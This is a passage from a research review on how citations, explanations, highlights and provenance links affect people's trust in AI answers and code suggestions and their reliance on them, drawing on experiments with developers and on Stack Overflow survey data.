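Citations raised trust in two of these studies, reduced reliance on wrong answers in a third, and lowered trust in a fourth when researchers broke them down into claims. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well Theta had justified its answer. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90, while participants' agreement with those answers fell from 78% to 68%.

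This is possible because most people did not open the links. They may have given higher ratings because sources were present, while the minority who read the sources found the error and changed their answer. The researchers might have concluded that sources mislead people if they had measured only ratings, and they would have missed that risk if they had measured only agreement. A company testing provenance links on developers could get the same mixed result if it gave them a questionnaire and recorded which wrong suggestions they accepted.

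The quality of the sources matters just as much. Kim and colleagues' links usually led to a page with the correct answer, so readers could discover when Theta was wrong. They cannot discover this from a random link, and may not from a relevant one if its author made the same mistake as the AI. Kim and colleagues chose favourable conditions, and whether real citations support their claims is a separate question.

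Conditions may be even less favourable for code. Brazil's population is a published figure, but no page is likely to state whether this particular shop should send guests a receipt. The closest equivalent to Kim and colleagues' sources would be a link to a specification or test that covers guest orders, rather than to a similar function such as `sendInvoice`.

The tasks also differed in how much work it took to act on a doubt. Kim and colleagues' participants only had to choose between two answers, so anyone who found a mistake could act on it at once. In PaperTrail, participants had to rewrite a technical paragraph about unfamiliar research. The work varies for developers too. Rejecting a one-line completion takes a keystroke, but rejecting part of a large pull request from an agent may take hours. Evidence that makes a developer doubt both equally could change only her decision about the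 completion.

PaperTrail's baseline already included citations, so the fall in trust came from replacing ordinary links with more detailed and more critical evidence. This does not contradict the finding that people trust an answer more when it has links.

### Pooled results and the role of feedback

Most reviews that combine many experiments cover explanations rather than sources. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a weak correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

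Results on the quality of decisions are mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which reliance became less appropriate and six with no clear effect. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results, found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with AI. Few of those results involved generative AI.

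The same team later published a much larger analysis that covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, and by more when the AI gave an explanation. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone.

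Explanations may have raised scores in this analysis without improving people's judgement. If an AI is better than the person using it, an explanation that merely persuades her to follow it will raise her score. Consistent with this, Vaccaro and colleagues found large gains over people working alone only where the AI was better than the person. They also call the result on explanations exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

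Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had given participants this kind of feedback. People and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations without feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both.

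The second figure is uncertain because it is based on only 24 results, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the studies that provided it may explain the difference. The idea is still reasonable, because people can learn which explanations to believe only if they sometimes discover that one was wrong, which participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did.

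Developers get more feedback than that, but it is uneven. If the null check had broken the project's tests, the developer would know within minutes and might read the next rationale more carefully. Because it didn't, she will learn of the mistake only if a guest complains about a missing receipt, perhaps weeks later. By then she may not connect the complaint with the suggestion or its rationale.

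## Experiments with developers

Unlike the people in those studies, developers can check a suggestion by reading the diff, running the code or comparing it with the rest of the project. But few experiments have varied the evidence beside a code suggestion and recorded what programmers then did. The closest to a direct test of trust is the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, who measured how participants felt about an AI reviewer and how often they followed its advice.

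### Trust and agreement in AI code review

In May 2025, Gao and colleagues recruited 34 people online to accept or reject nine pull requests. The pull requests came from a public collection of algorithms in Python, and each changed fewer than 55 lines. An AI reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants always saw the diff and the recommendation, but the amount of explanation varied.

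For three of the pull requests, participants saw the verdict alone. For another three, a panel beside the code also listed five to ten review comments on matters such as naming, missing tests and efficiency. For the remaining three, the tool showed the comments and highlighted the code they were based on. Moving the mouse over a highlight opened a longer explanation connecting that code to the comment and the verdict. Participants saw the three displays in random order. After each one, they rated the system on seven statements, for example that they could count on it to be correct all the time.

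| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.41 | 66.67% | 164 seconds |
| Verdict and comments | 3.77 | 89.22% | 148 seconds |
| Verdict, comments and explanations in the diff | 3.99 | 77.45% | 166 seconds |

Trust rose with each addition, but agreement was highest with the comments alone. To find out which displays differed, the researchers compared them in pairs. Making three comparisons increases the risk of a significant result arising by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

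| Comparison | Difference in trust | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Comments against verdict only | +0.36 (corrected p = 0.14) | +23 points (corrected p < 0.001) |
| Explanations in the diff against comments | +0.22 (corrected p = 0.28) | −12 points (corrected p = 0.06) |
| Explanations in the diff against verdict only | +0.58 (corrected p < 0.001) | +11 points (corrected p = 0.23) |

Only two of the six differences remain significant after correction. Compared with a bare verdict, adding comments made participants follow the verdict more often, and the fullest display made them trust the system more. The finding that participants trusted one display most but followed another most depends on the middle row, where neither difference is significant. After correction, the data are consistent with a fall in agreement of anywhere from about zero to 24 points. The gap between trust and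 agreement is therefore plausible, but this experiment does not establish it.

The effect on trust also varied by statement. Explanations significantly changed how much participants agreed that the system worked well, was reliable, could outperform a novice human and was pleasant to use for decisions. They did not significantly change agreement with the statement closest to reliance, that participants felt safe relying on the system to get the right answers.

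### Agreement with an AI that was always right

Every AI verdict in the experiment matched what the project had done with the pull request. Agreeing with the AI therefore always meant giving the right answer, and developers could not over-rely on it. All of their decisions belong in the top row of the four-outcome table.

With the comments, the share of right answers rose from 67% to 89%. The experiment included no wrong advice, so the rise could be due to persuasion as easily as to better checking.

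Participants agreed with the verdicts less often when explanations appeared in the diff, which Gao and colleagues suggest may reflect better-calibrated trust and more informed decisions. In their data, however, the lower agreement can only reflect mistakes. If the drop is real, the extra explanations made participants overrule about one in eight of the correct verdicts they would otherwise have followed.

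The explanations could still be worth having if they exposed enough wrong verdicts. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. Over 100 pull requests, a fall of 12 points on the 80 right verdicts would mean about nine fewer good decisions, so participants would have to catch about nine more of the 20 wrong verdicts to make up for this. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the loss is between 10 and 11 decisions, and even catching all 10 wrong verdicts would not offset it. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but merging a serious fault usually does more harm than rejecting a good change. In that case, a smaller improvement in detection would be enough.

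Participants' written explanations of their decisions show some signs of the scrutiny that Gao and colleagues have in mind. Participants expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning only when they saw the fullest display. One accepted a change that the AI recommended rejecting, and wrote, "The argumentation seems plausible to me, but the final decision contradicts it." A careful reader should notice such a contradiction, but here noticing it led to an answer that was counted as wrong.

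Such remarks were rare. With the fullest display, participants mentioned the AI's recommendation in only 11 of their 102 reasons, and some of those mentions were favourable. Agreement fell by 12 decisions, so most of the fall came without any written objection to the AI. People may scrutinize a review without writing about it.

Developers may also agree with an AI without relying on it. Participants who saw only the verdict never mentioned it in their reasons, but they gave the same answer as the AI two-thirds of the time. Many may have read the code and come to the same conclusion. Since nobody reviewed pull requests without an AI verdict, the experiment can't show whether a bare verdict had any influence.

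### What participants read, and who they were

Although the differences in time were not significant, participants who saw comments must, on average, have skimmed them or spent less time on the code. The comments averaged 320 words, which takes about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Anyone who read all of that in the average time would have had little more than a minute for the code, compared with 164 seconds for participants who saw only the verdict. This need not have been careless, because a reviewer can use a good comment to decide where to look.

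The explanations in the diff added another 473 words on average. Reading everything would have taken more than three minutes, longer than participants typically spent on the whole task. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from seeing the highlights rather than reading the explanations, much as links raised trust among chatbot users even though hardly anyone opened them.

The software that assigned pull requests to displays also had a flaw. It shuffled the sets of pull requests by sorting them, with the equivalent of a coin flip for each comparison. Coin flips produce probabilities such as 1/8, 1/4 or 3/8, but never the 1/6 that each possible order of three sets should have. Some sets therefore appeared too often with some displays. If one of those sets was unusually easy to judge, it would have improved the results for that display. Each participant saw one easy, one medium and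 one hard pull request with every display, which limits this bias. But the main analysis compares averages for each display and does not adjust for the particular pull requests.

Of the 34 participants, 16 gave their job as some kind of software developer, 8 were students, 9 chose "Other" and one is unaccounted for. They rated their own Python skills at 3.18 out of 5 on average, and at least one person chose the lowest rating. The fastest participant finished the whole study in just over four minutes, and Gao and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis. Nobody owned the code or would have to maintain it, so the participants had less reason to be careful than a developer reviewing a change to her own project.

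The experiment also tested rationales rather than sources. The explanations pointed to the code under review, and the system did not look up other code, documentation or past reviews. For the null check, a similar system would highlight and explain the new line without linking to `sendInvoice`. The model wrote the longer explanations in a second step, after giving its verdict, so they may be rationalizations, as the researchers acknowledge.

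The experiment also cannot show that placing explanations in the diff is better than placing them beside it, although Gao and colleagues recommend this to designers. The fullest display had highlights, but it also had more than twice as much text. A fairer test would compare the same text in both places. Gao and colleagues propose a different follow-up that would combine each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

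### Correct and incorrect suggestions

A larger experiment on a related task did include wrong suggestions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. Some researchers hope developers can review a short assertion about what a function should do instead of reading all the code.

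Each participant judged about ten assertions, roughly half of them wrong. Some assertions had no comment, and others had an AI-written comment describing them in English. Some comments were exact, while others left out part of the assertion, added a condition that wasn't there, or did both.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. If the researchers had used only correct assertions, as Gao and colleagues used only correct verdicts, they would have missed how often participants accepted incorrect ones. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at roughly 4 out of 5.

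One function took two lists and returned the items that appeared in both, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong. For the same function, 92% recognized the correct assertion.

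Kaufman and colleagues preregistered a prediction that comments would help. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, and their effect was no better for wrong assertions than for right ones. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no comment, though participants spent about 20 seconds longer when they had one.

Incomplete comments may have done harm. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with them and 63% with no comment, a difference that was not significant. Accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, but this result is fragile because p was only 0.037, with no correction for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that incomplete comments raised confidence, from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 (p = 0.005), without improving accuracy.

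The comments probably failed because they only restated the assertion in English. An accurate comment on a wrong assertion repeats the mistake, and the programmer still has to compare it with what the function should do. An incomplete comment may leave out the part that is wrong. A rationale that only restated the null check would be no more useful.

Ten more programmers did the task while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through an example that would break it. In the main experiment, participants who caught a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. More experienced programmers were no more accurate, and neither were people who used language models more.

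The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the functions were short exercises. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many wrong assertions developers will see now. It is better evidence that a fluent description does not help people find the mistakes that remain.

### Comments and how much code programmers keep

Comments inside the code, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, can also change how much AI code people use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave each of 173 programmers one of five JavaScript exercises. The programmers first worked alone for up to ten minutes. They then received a ChatGPT solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked.

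The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code matched the AI's code, ignoring the comments. Programmers who received comments ended up with code about a third of a standard deviation closer to the AI's version (p = 0.027). The effect was about the same for novices and experts. This is a little surprising if comments work by making code easier to understand, because experts should need them less. Li and colleagues suggest that experts may take comments as a sign of quality, which would be a form of persuasion.

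Participants had also rated how much they trusted AI code generators and how much they expected them to benefit programmers. These ratings did not significantly predict how much of the AI's code they used. *Would you fix this code for me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), an earlier experiment, varied the comments on a code repair and whether the repair came from a human or a machine, but it relied on programmers' own reports of their trust and their intention to reuse the code. The JavaScript result is a reason not to assume that such answers predict what programmers will do.

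All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so more adoption was harmless here, but the same effect could have spread errors if the code had been wrong. The commented and uncommented solutions also came from separate prompts, so the code itself may have differed as well as the comments. Although the researchers had each programmer's first attempt, they analysed similarity, not whether the revised code was better. Adding some wrong solutions to this design could show how often programmers replace a right answer with a wrong one and whether comments make that more likely.

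### Values from a running program

The code's behavior when it runs is a more promising kind of evidence. Such evidence has a longer history in automated program repair, where a tool generates many patches for a bug and keeps those that pass the project's tests. Some of these patches pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug. *Show Me Why It's Correct* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Eladawy and colleagues in which a plausible but wrong patch cut developers' success rate by 65%, compared with debugging without a patch.

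Wang, Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a real bug in a statistics library. A function multiplies the sizes of two samples, then multiplies the result by their sum plus one. In the failing test, each sample has 1,500 items, so the answer should be 2,250,000 × 3,001, or about 6.75 billion. Ordinary whole numbers in the programming language can't exceed about 2.15 billion, so the result wraps round to a negative number. The function then takes its square root, gets an invalid value, and the test fails.

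A repair tool found 33 patches that passed every test. The failing test required only that the final result be greater than 0.1, so several patches passed with a wrong formula. The correct patch kept the original formula and stored the first product in a type that can hold larger numbers.

The researchers built a tool called iFix to help developers choose between patches. It runs the buggy code and several patched versions, and lists the values of the relevant variables side by side, with the differences in colour. A developer can see the invalid square root, trace it back to the negative number, and work out that the number was too large. She then has a reason to prefer the patch that changes only the type.

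In an experiment with 28 developers, iFix raised the success rate by 40% and reduced the time by 36% compared with inspecting patches by hand. Compared with an earlier tool that narrows down the patches by asking questions, it raised the success rate by only 8% but reduced the time by 33%. Many of the candidate patches were wrong, so these figures reflect whether developers could choose between right and wrong code.

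Developers' confidence in their final patch also rose, by 50% compared with manual inspection and 20% compared with the earlier tool. In the comparison with the earlier tool, confidence rose more than success did. This could mean that iFix made some developers surer of a wrong patch, although percentage changes on two different scales are hard to compare. iFix also groups similar patches so that developers have fewer to inspect, which may account for part of its benefit.

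*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) had already applied the same idea to code from AI assistants. It used live programming, in which the editor keeps showing a program's values as the programmer works. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) used the results of running code to explain patches. Its system, AutoSD, imitates how a programmer forms a hypothesis about a bug, tests it and draws a conclusion. In a human study, these explanations could improve developers' assessment of patches, and most student participants missed the explanations when they were absent.

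AutoSD's explanations can include the outcome of a test that the developer could repeat, whereas the comments on assertions only describe the code. This may be why AutoSD's explanations helped and the comments did not, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

Even when developers can see the values from running code, they still have to choose the right run to find a bug. A developer would discover the missing receipt only if she ran a guest order from start to finish and noticed that no email went out.

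### Highlights and explanations attached to the code

Another approach is to show developers which parts of a suggestion to doubt. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared two ways of doing this in an experiment with 30 programmers. One highlighted the words and symbols to which the code-generating model had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted those that a separate model predicted programmers would edit. The experiment also included completions with no highlights.

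Highlights from the editing model led to faster work and more targeted edits, while highlights based on generation probabilities did not. A model may give a variable name a low probability because many other names would have been just as good, and give a common line a high probability even though it is wrong for this project. The null check is probably such a line, since so many functions begin with one. A highlight based on probability might leave it unmarked, which the developer could take as a sign that it is safe.

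Participants also asked for explanations of the highlights, to help them find the underlying bugs. A highlight shows developers where to look but not what to look for. It reduces the time a check takes, but can improve the check only if it marks the right code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses this need for accuracy, using pairs of incorrect programs and small repairs to develop confidence marks that correspond to how likely each part of the code is to need changing. It relies on the earlier experiment for evidence that accurate marks help developers.

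*Ivie* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) attaches explanations to code in much the same way as the fullest display in the code review experiment. It places short descriptions beside each block of a new suggestion and beneath individual expressions to help programmers understand unfamiliar code piece by piece. As with the comments on assertions, these explanations may not be enough to reveal a mistake.

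Explanations can also contradict the evidence they come with. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) concerns explanations for warnings from security scanners, which examine code without running it. In a preliminary study, some explanations presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities. Developers in a later workshop liked seeing the path that data took through the code, but could not always tell how the written explanation related to it. They also found the text too long, even after the researchers shortened it.

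### How the diff is presented

Almost all experiments on code review give every participant some form of diff, so they cannot show whether having one raises trust. A few have compared different kinds of diff. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier experiments on helping reviewers understand changes, including one on a tool that simplifies diffs and one on splitting a mixed change into separate parts. Four of these experiments had between 10 and 18 participants. Of those four, only the experiment on splitting changes measured whether the reviews were correct. The other three used questionnaires to test how well participants understood the change.

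The problem has become more pressing as agents produce larger pull requests. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, argue that showing changes one file after another, as is usual, hides how they are connected. They examined 15 pull requests in detail and found 110 cases in which a reviewer would need to read one changed function to understand another. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files.

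Their alternative starts with a function that no other changed function uses, then shows the functions it calls, in order. Seven developers, four of them academic researchers, reviewed one pull request in this layout and one in GitHub's. The new layout helped them orient themselves and move between related pieces of code. However, some functions appeared several times, and changes outside functions were easier to miss. The study was qualitative and did not test whether reviewers would accept fewer bad AI suggestions.

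Meta has tested showing AI changes on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes a patch to address it. In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change when the patches were shown, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. Meta withdrew the tool, investigated, and found that reviewers were checking the AI patches.

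In a second trial, Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers, while the developers who wrote the changes could still see them in full. The increase in reviewing time fell to 1.2% and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that displaying a suggestion takes up attention even when the viewer doesn't have to act on it. Because the two trials ran one after the other, the comparison between them is less reliable than the comparison within each.

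Maddila and colleagues treated the longer reviews as a harm to avoid. But hiding the patches from reviewers left the code's authors to catch the bad ones. If reviewers were catching errors that the authors would have missed, some of the extra review time was useful; otherwise, they were duplicating the authors' work. The trials measured time but not the correctness of the patches that people accepted, so they can't show which was the case.

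### Retrieved evidence and provenance links

No controlled experiment appears to have compared developers who saw retrieved evidence or provenance links beside a code suggestion with developers who did not. The effect of such evidence on developers' trust, their acceptance of suggestions and their ability to judge them correctly is therefore unknown. Research on links for AI-written code has focused on other questions. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025), for instance, compares the code that assistants write with the code at the links they provide.

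Some researchers use "provenance" to mean only whether a person or a machine wrote the code. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Tang and colleagues observed 28 developers in a laboratory in 2024 and found that they could not reliably recognize machine-written code without help. A label can tell developers which code is machine-written and may prompt a more careful review. But the label is the same on good and bad suggestions from one assistant, so it cannot help a developer choose between them.

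An experiment now in preparation would come closer to answering whether evidence raises developers' trust. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 documents about how software projects are responding to AI agents. Twenty-two of them raised the concern that projects lose the prompts, actions and decisions behind AI-written code, but none of the 22 tested whether keeping a record of this information helps reviewers find defects.

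Treude and Baltes plan to have developers review agents' changes with one of four displays: the diff alone, the diff with the original prompt, the diff with a short rationale, or the diff with the full record of the agent's session. They will measure the defects found, false alarms, whether decisions to accept are correct, and the time taken. A full record can include the files an agent opened and the commands it ran, so it could describe the agent's work more faithfully than a list of sources that a model compiles afterwards. It is also much longer, and a reviewer who needs to know about guest receipts may have to read a lot to find out that the agent never considered them.

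## What developers say and do: interviews, observation and surveys

Until researchers run experiments like the one Treude and Baltes are planning, much of what we know about developers comes from asking them about their work or watching them do it. Interviews can reveal what developers look for in a suggestion and why, and surveys can estimate how common a view is. Neither can show the effect of adding a link or a rationale, because that requires comparing the same suggestions with and without it. Developers who sincerely say they want to see sources may never open them.

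### What developers look for in a suggestion

Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 software engineers at a large technology company in July and August 2022, just after GitHub opened Copilot to everyone. All 17 had used it, nine of them daily. In the week before the interview, the researchers asked each engineer to save screenshots and notes of moments when an AI tool pleased, disappointed or surprised them, so they could discuss real suggestions instead of general impressions.

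The engineers mostly judged the tool by whether it saved them work. One trusted Copilot even though its code might not run, "because I can always go back and modify it a little bit". This engineer was relying on mistakes being easy to fix more than on the suggestion being correct. The engineers' trust in the same tool also varied with the difficulty of the task and the stakes.

Some engineers wanted to know how the tool worked. One said that this "gives me more trust", because their trust depended on whether they agreed with its approach. If so, evidence could also lower trust when a developer disagrees with the approach it shows. Another engineer trusted Copilot more after reading about the privacy laws that apply to it. Those laws may be a good reason to let the tool see a company's code, but not to think that a particular suggestion is correct. A questionnaire about trust in the tool could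 easily mix trust in how it handles code with trust in its suggestions.

Wang and colleagues concluded that existing tools gave developers too little help in judging suggestions, which made their judgements slow and sometimes biased. They then showed 12 other developers designs for three additions: indicators of a suggestion's quality, a dashboard of usage statistics, and controls for telling the AI what the developer intended. The researchers thought all three showed promise, but they based this on the developers' comments and could not test whether the additions would improve decisions. Usage statistics are particularly risky because a count of accepted suggestions doesn't show how many were right.

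Developers also rely on each other. For *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers recruited through Reddit, Twitter and LinkedIn. The developers learned what the tools could do from other users' experiences, and used signals from online communities to judge particular suggestions. The researchers then showed 11 developers designs that added such signals to Copilot. Other people's approval is quick to read and could be useful for a common task, such as calling a popular library. It would be less useful for the null check, because programmers elsewhere do not know that this shop's guests expect receipts.

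*Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (2025) combined a survey of 29 developers with observation of ten. Developers most often judged a suggestion by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. A rationale could help them understand it, but the null check is easy to understand and seems correct even though it is wrong for this shop. Developers also changed their minds after accepting code, and kept only 52% of the original suggestions. The other 48% was not necessarily wrong, since developers may accept code as a rough draft that they intend to rewrite.

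### What developers do when someone is watching

Interviews can give too favourable a picture of how people work. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked them how they kept their code secure. Each developer then took a practical test in the same session, thinking aloud while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, for tasks that involved security.

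Nobody in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had just described the relevant weakness to the interviewer. The interview had probably primed them to think about security, so they may be even less likely to mention it in ordinary work. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree, and the tool did not label which was which. Neither experience with AI nor experience coding without it reliably predicted who did better.

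Bappy and colleagues describe this as a shift from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it while reviewing code. They had no comparison group without AI, so the evidence for this shift rests partly on participants' memories of their earlier habits. If the shift is real, developers now depend more on what the tool shows them at review time.

Some participants had devised their own precautions, such as limiting what an agent was allowed to do, or asking the AI at the end whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues report that these precautions worked when people used them. Developers who ask the AI are getting a rationale from the same model that wrote the code, so an answer of "no concerns" is weak evidence. A specific concern is more useful because the developer can check it.

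Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers containing insecure code. Developers often trusted the code, even when it used MD5, an outdated way of scrambling data such as passwords. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Such a reminder tells the developer what to look for without supporting the suggestion. In the receipt example, the question "What should happen for guests?" would probably help more than the link to `sendInvoice`.

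A larger study suggests that developers do spend time checking. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 people a practical task in Python or Java, designed to take about 25 minutes. Most came from university software engineering courses, though three-quarters had done an internship or worked in industry. Afterwards, the participants watched recordings of their own screens, divided them into about 20 intervals, and labelled what they had been trying to do, what they did, which tool they used and how they felt.

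Participants with AI focused more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results than those without it. This can be consistent with the finding that chatbot users seldom open links, because a programmer can check an answer by running it. But Wu and colleagues put people who rarely or never programmed with AI in the group without it, so the two groups may have worked differently regardless of the AI. The labels also don't show whether the checking succeeded, since someone who checks the wrong thing would choose the same label as someone who finds the bug.

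### Tools that link code to files or prompts

CopilotLens, the prototype by Ye and colleagues that links a change to the files that probably influenced it, also summarizes the changes to each file in a side panel. If the developer asks for more about a change, a model describes the coding conventions the change follows and suggests other ways to write it.

For the null check, the alternatives might be more useful than the links. If one alternative took the email address from the order instead of the customer record, the developer might realize that guests have an address too. A link to `sendInvoice` could only show that the project has handled missing customers this way before.

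Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues as evidence that developers trust suggestions more when they understand the assumptions and context behind them. Their own evaluation of CopilotLens with students and professionals is still only planned, so their paper does not show whether a list of probable influences raises trust or what happens when the list is wrong.

Other tools link code to the prompt that produced it. This link is easier to make accurate because the tool can record the prompt when the developer sends it instead of inferring it afterwards. It also serves a different purpose, which is to show what the developer asked for. A reviewer who sees the prompt "stop `sendReceipt` crashing when there is no customer" can tell that nobody mentioned guest receipts. The developer who wrote the prompt learns less from it, though it may help her months later.

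In their bachelor's thesis, *Tracybot*, Khval, Albu and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for VS Code. It highlights AI-written code and shows the prompts behind it, including earlier prompts in which the developer and the agent planned the change. Seven people discussed the first version in a focus group, and 24 people, mostly students, later answered a survey about screenshots of the second. When asked how intuitive the interface was, 17 of the 24 chose one of the top three ratings on a six-point scale. Participants thought the tool would help with code review, but there were concerns that managers could use it to monitor developers. The evaluation covered how usable people found the tool and did not measure whether they would catch more mistakes with it.

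*Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) presents EvoGraph, a tool that shows prompts and code changes together as a branching history, so that a developer can return to an earlier version or compare two attempts. In a more demanding test, twenty people did two programming tasks using EvoGraph and a more conventional AI interface, in an order that varied between participants. Participants reported that EvoGraph made it easier to keep track of the AI's changes and took less mental effort. These opinions are about the whole tool, so they cannot show how much the links to prompts contributed.

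Before building EvoGraph, the researchers interviewed eight developers, who disagreed about whether they wanted to see the history of AI prompts when reviewing other people's code. One did not care how a colleague had prompted the AI if the code "works and it looks good". Others thought the history would help them find likely errors, and one would use it, much like a highlight, to decide "which sections to look at more". For that developer, the history would be only indirectly a reason to trust the code.

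### What the Stack Overflow surveys measure

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. In the 2026 survey, which had 30,903 responses, Stack Overflow (2026) asked "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in the respondent's workflow. The 14,304 people who responded to this question chose between six answers:

| Answer | Share |
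|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up the four answers that include some trust, got 87%, and called this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But the two surveys used different questions and answer options. Stack Overflow (2025) asked "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools" and offered a scale from high trust to high distrust. Of 33,244 respondents, 33% (not 31%) expressed some trust and 46% some distrust, which leaves about 22% in between. A developer who checks everything could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and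 "trust it when I can easily verify" in 2026 without changing her mind.

Figures for AI use are also hard to compare between years. In 2025, 79% of respondents used AI tools. According to *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article from the software training and consulting company Ardan Labs, 83% did in 2026. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow had changed this question too. Stack Overflow used to ask about AI in the "development process", but now asks about the respondent's "role at work" and lists kinds of tools to tick, which may remind people of tools they would have forgotten.

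| | 2025 | 2026 | Change in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 79% | 83% | Wider question, with a list of tools to tick |
| Have a favourable view of using them | 60% | 62% | "Favorable" became "somewhat favorable" |
| Express some trust in the output | 33% | 87% | Conditional statements replaced a scale from trust to distrust |

The answer options for the favourability question changed least, and the total share with a favourable view barely changed. The share with an unfavourable view also stayed about the same, at 20% in 2025 and 22% in 2026. If trust had nearly tripled, we would expect a bigger change in views of the tools. The share with a very favourable view did rise, from 23% to 32%, but some people who would have chosen "favorable" in 2025 may have chosen the stronger option in 2026 because "somewhat favorable" seemed too weak.

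The respondents are also volunteers, not a random sample. According to Our World in Data, most of the survey's publicity comes from Stack Overflow's own channels, so the site's regular users are more likely to answer. Even with identical questions, a small change from one year to the next could reflect a change in who answered.

Almost half of respondents tied their trust to easy verification. This is the most useful result for our question, and it fits the idea that evidence helps by making suggestions easier to check. But it is also the answer a responsible developer would want to give, and participants in Bappy and colleagues' study did not always act on what they had just told a researcher.

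Respondents also said they wanted AI to cite its sources, with 52% calling this very important, 27% important and 14% somewhat important. Stack Overflow, in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), takes this total of 93% to mean that trust requires attribution. The result is good evidence of what developers want, but respondents did not have to judge a suggestion with and without a source. Stack Overflow also has an interest in the result, because it licenses its data for AI and complains that AI tools do not always credit the people whose answers they use.

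Far fewer people reported checking sources. Only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, down from the year before. This figure cannot show that developers ignore sources, because it misses people who already checked there regularly and those who check documentation or code elsewhere. Still, people who want a link don't necessarily open it.

The 2025 survey also suggests that many developers need help finding mistakes more than they need explanations. Two-thirds of respondents had been frustrated by AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". The null check is a typical example. Only 16% had found it hard to understand how or why the code worked, so a rationale that merely explains the code would help with the less common problem.

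### Why use can rise without trust

Use and trust can move in opposite directions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of people learning to code who used AI tools rose from 63% to 73% between 2024 and 2025, while the share of learners with moderate or high trust in the output fell from 49% to 37%. Stack Overflow added a neutral option in 2025, which probably explains part of the fall in trust, but there is no sign that growing trust drove the growth in use.

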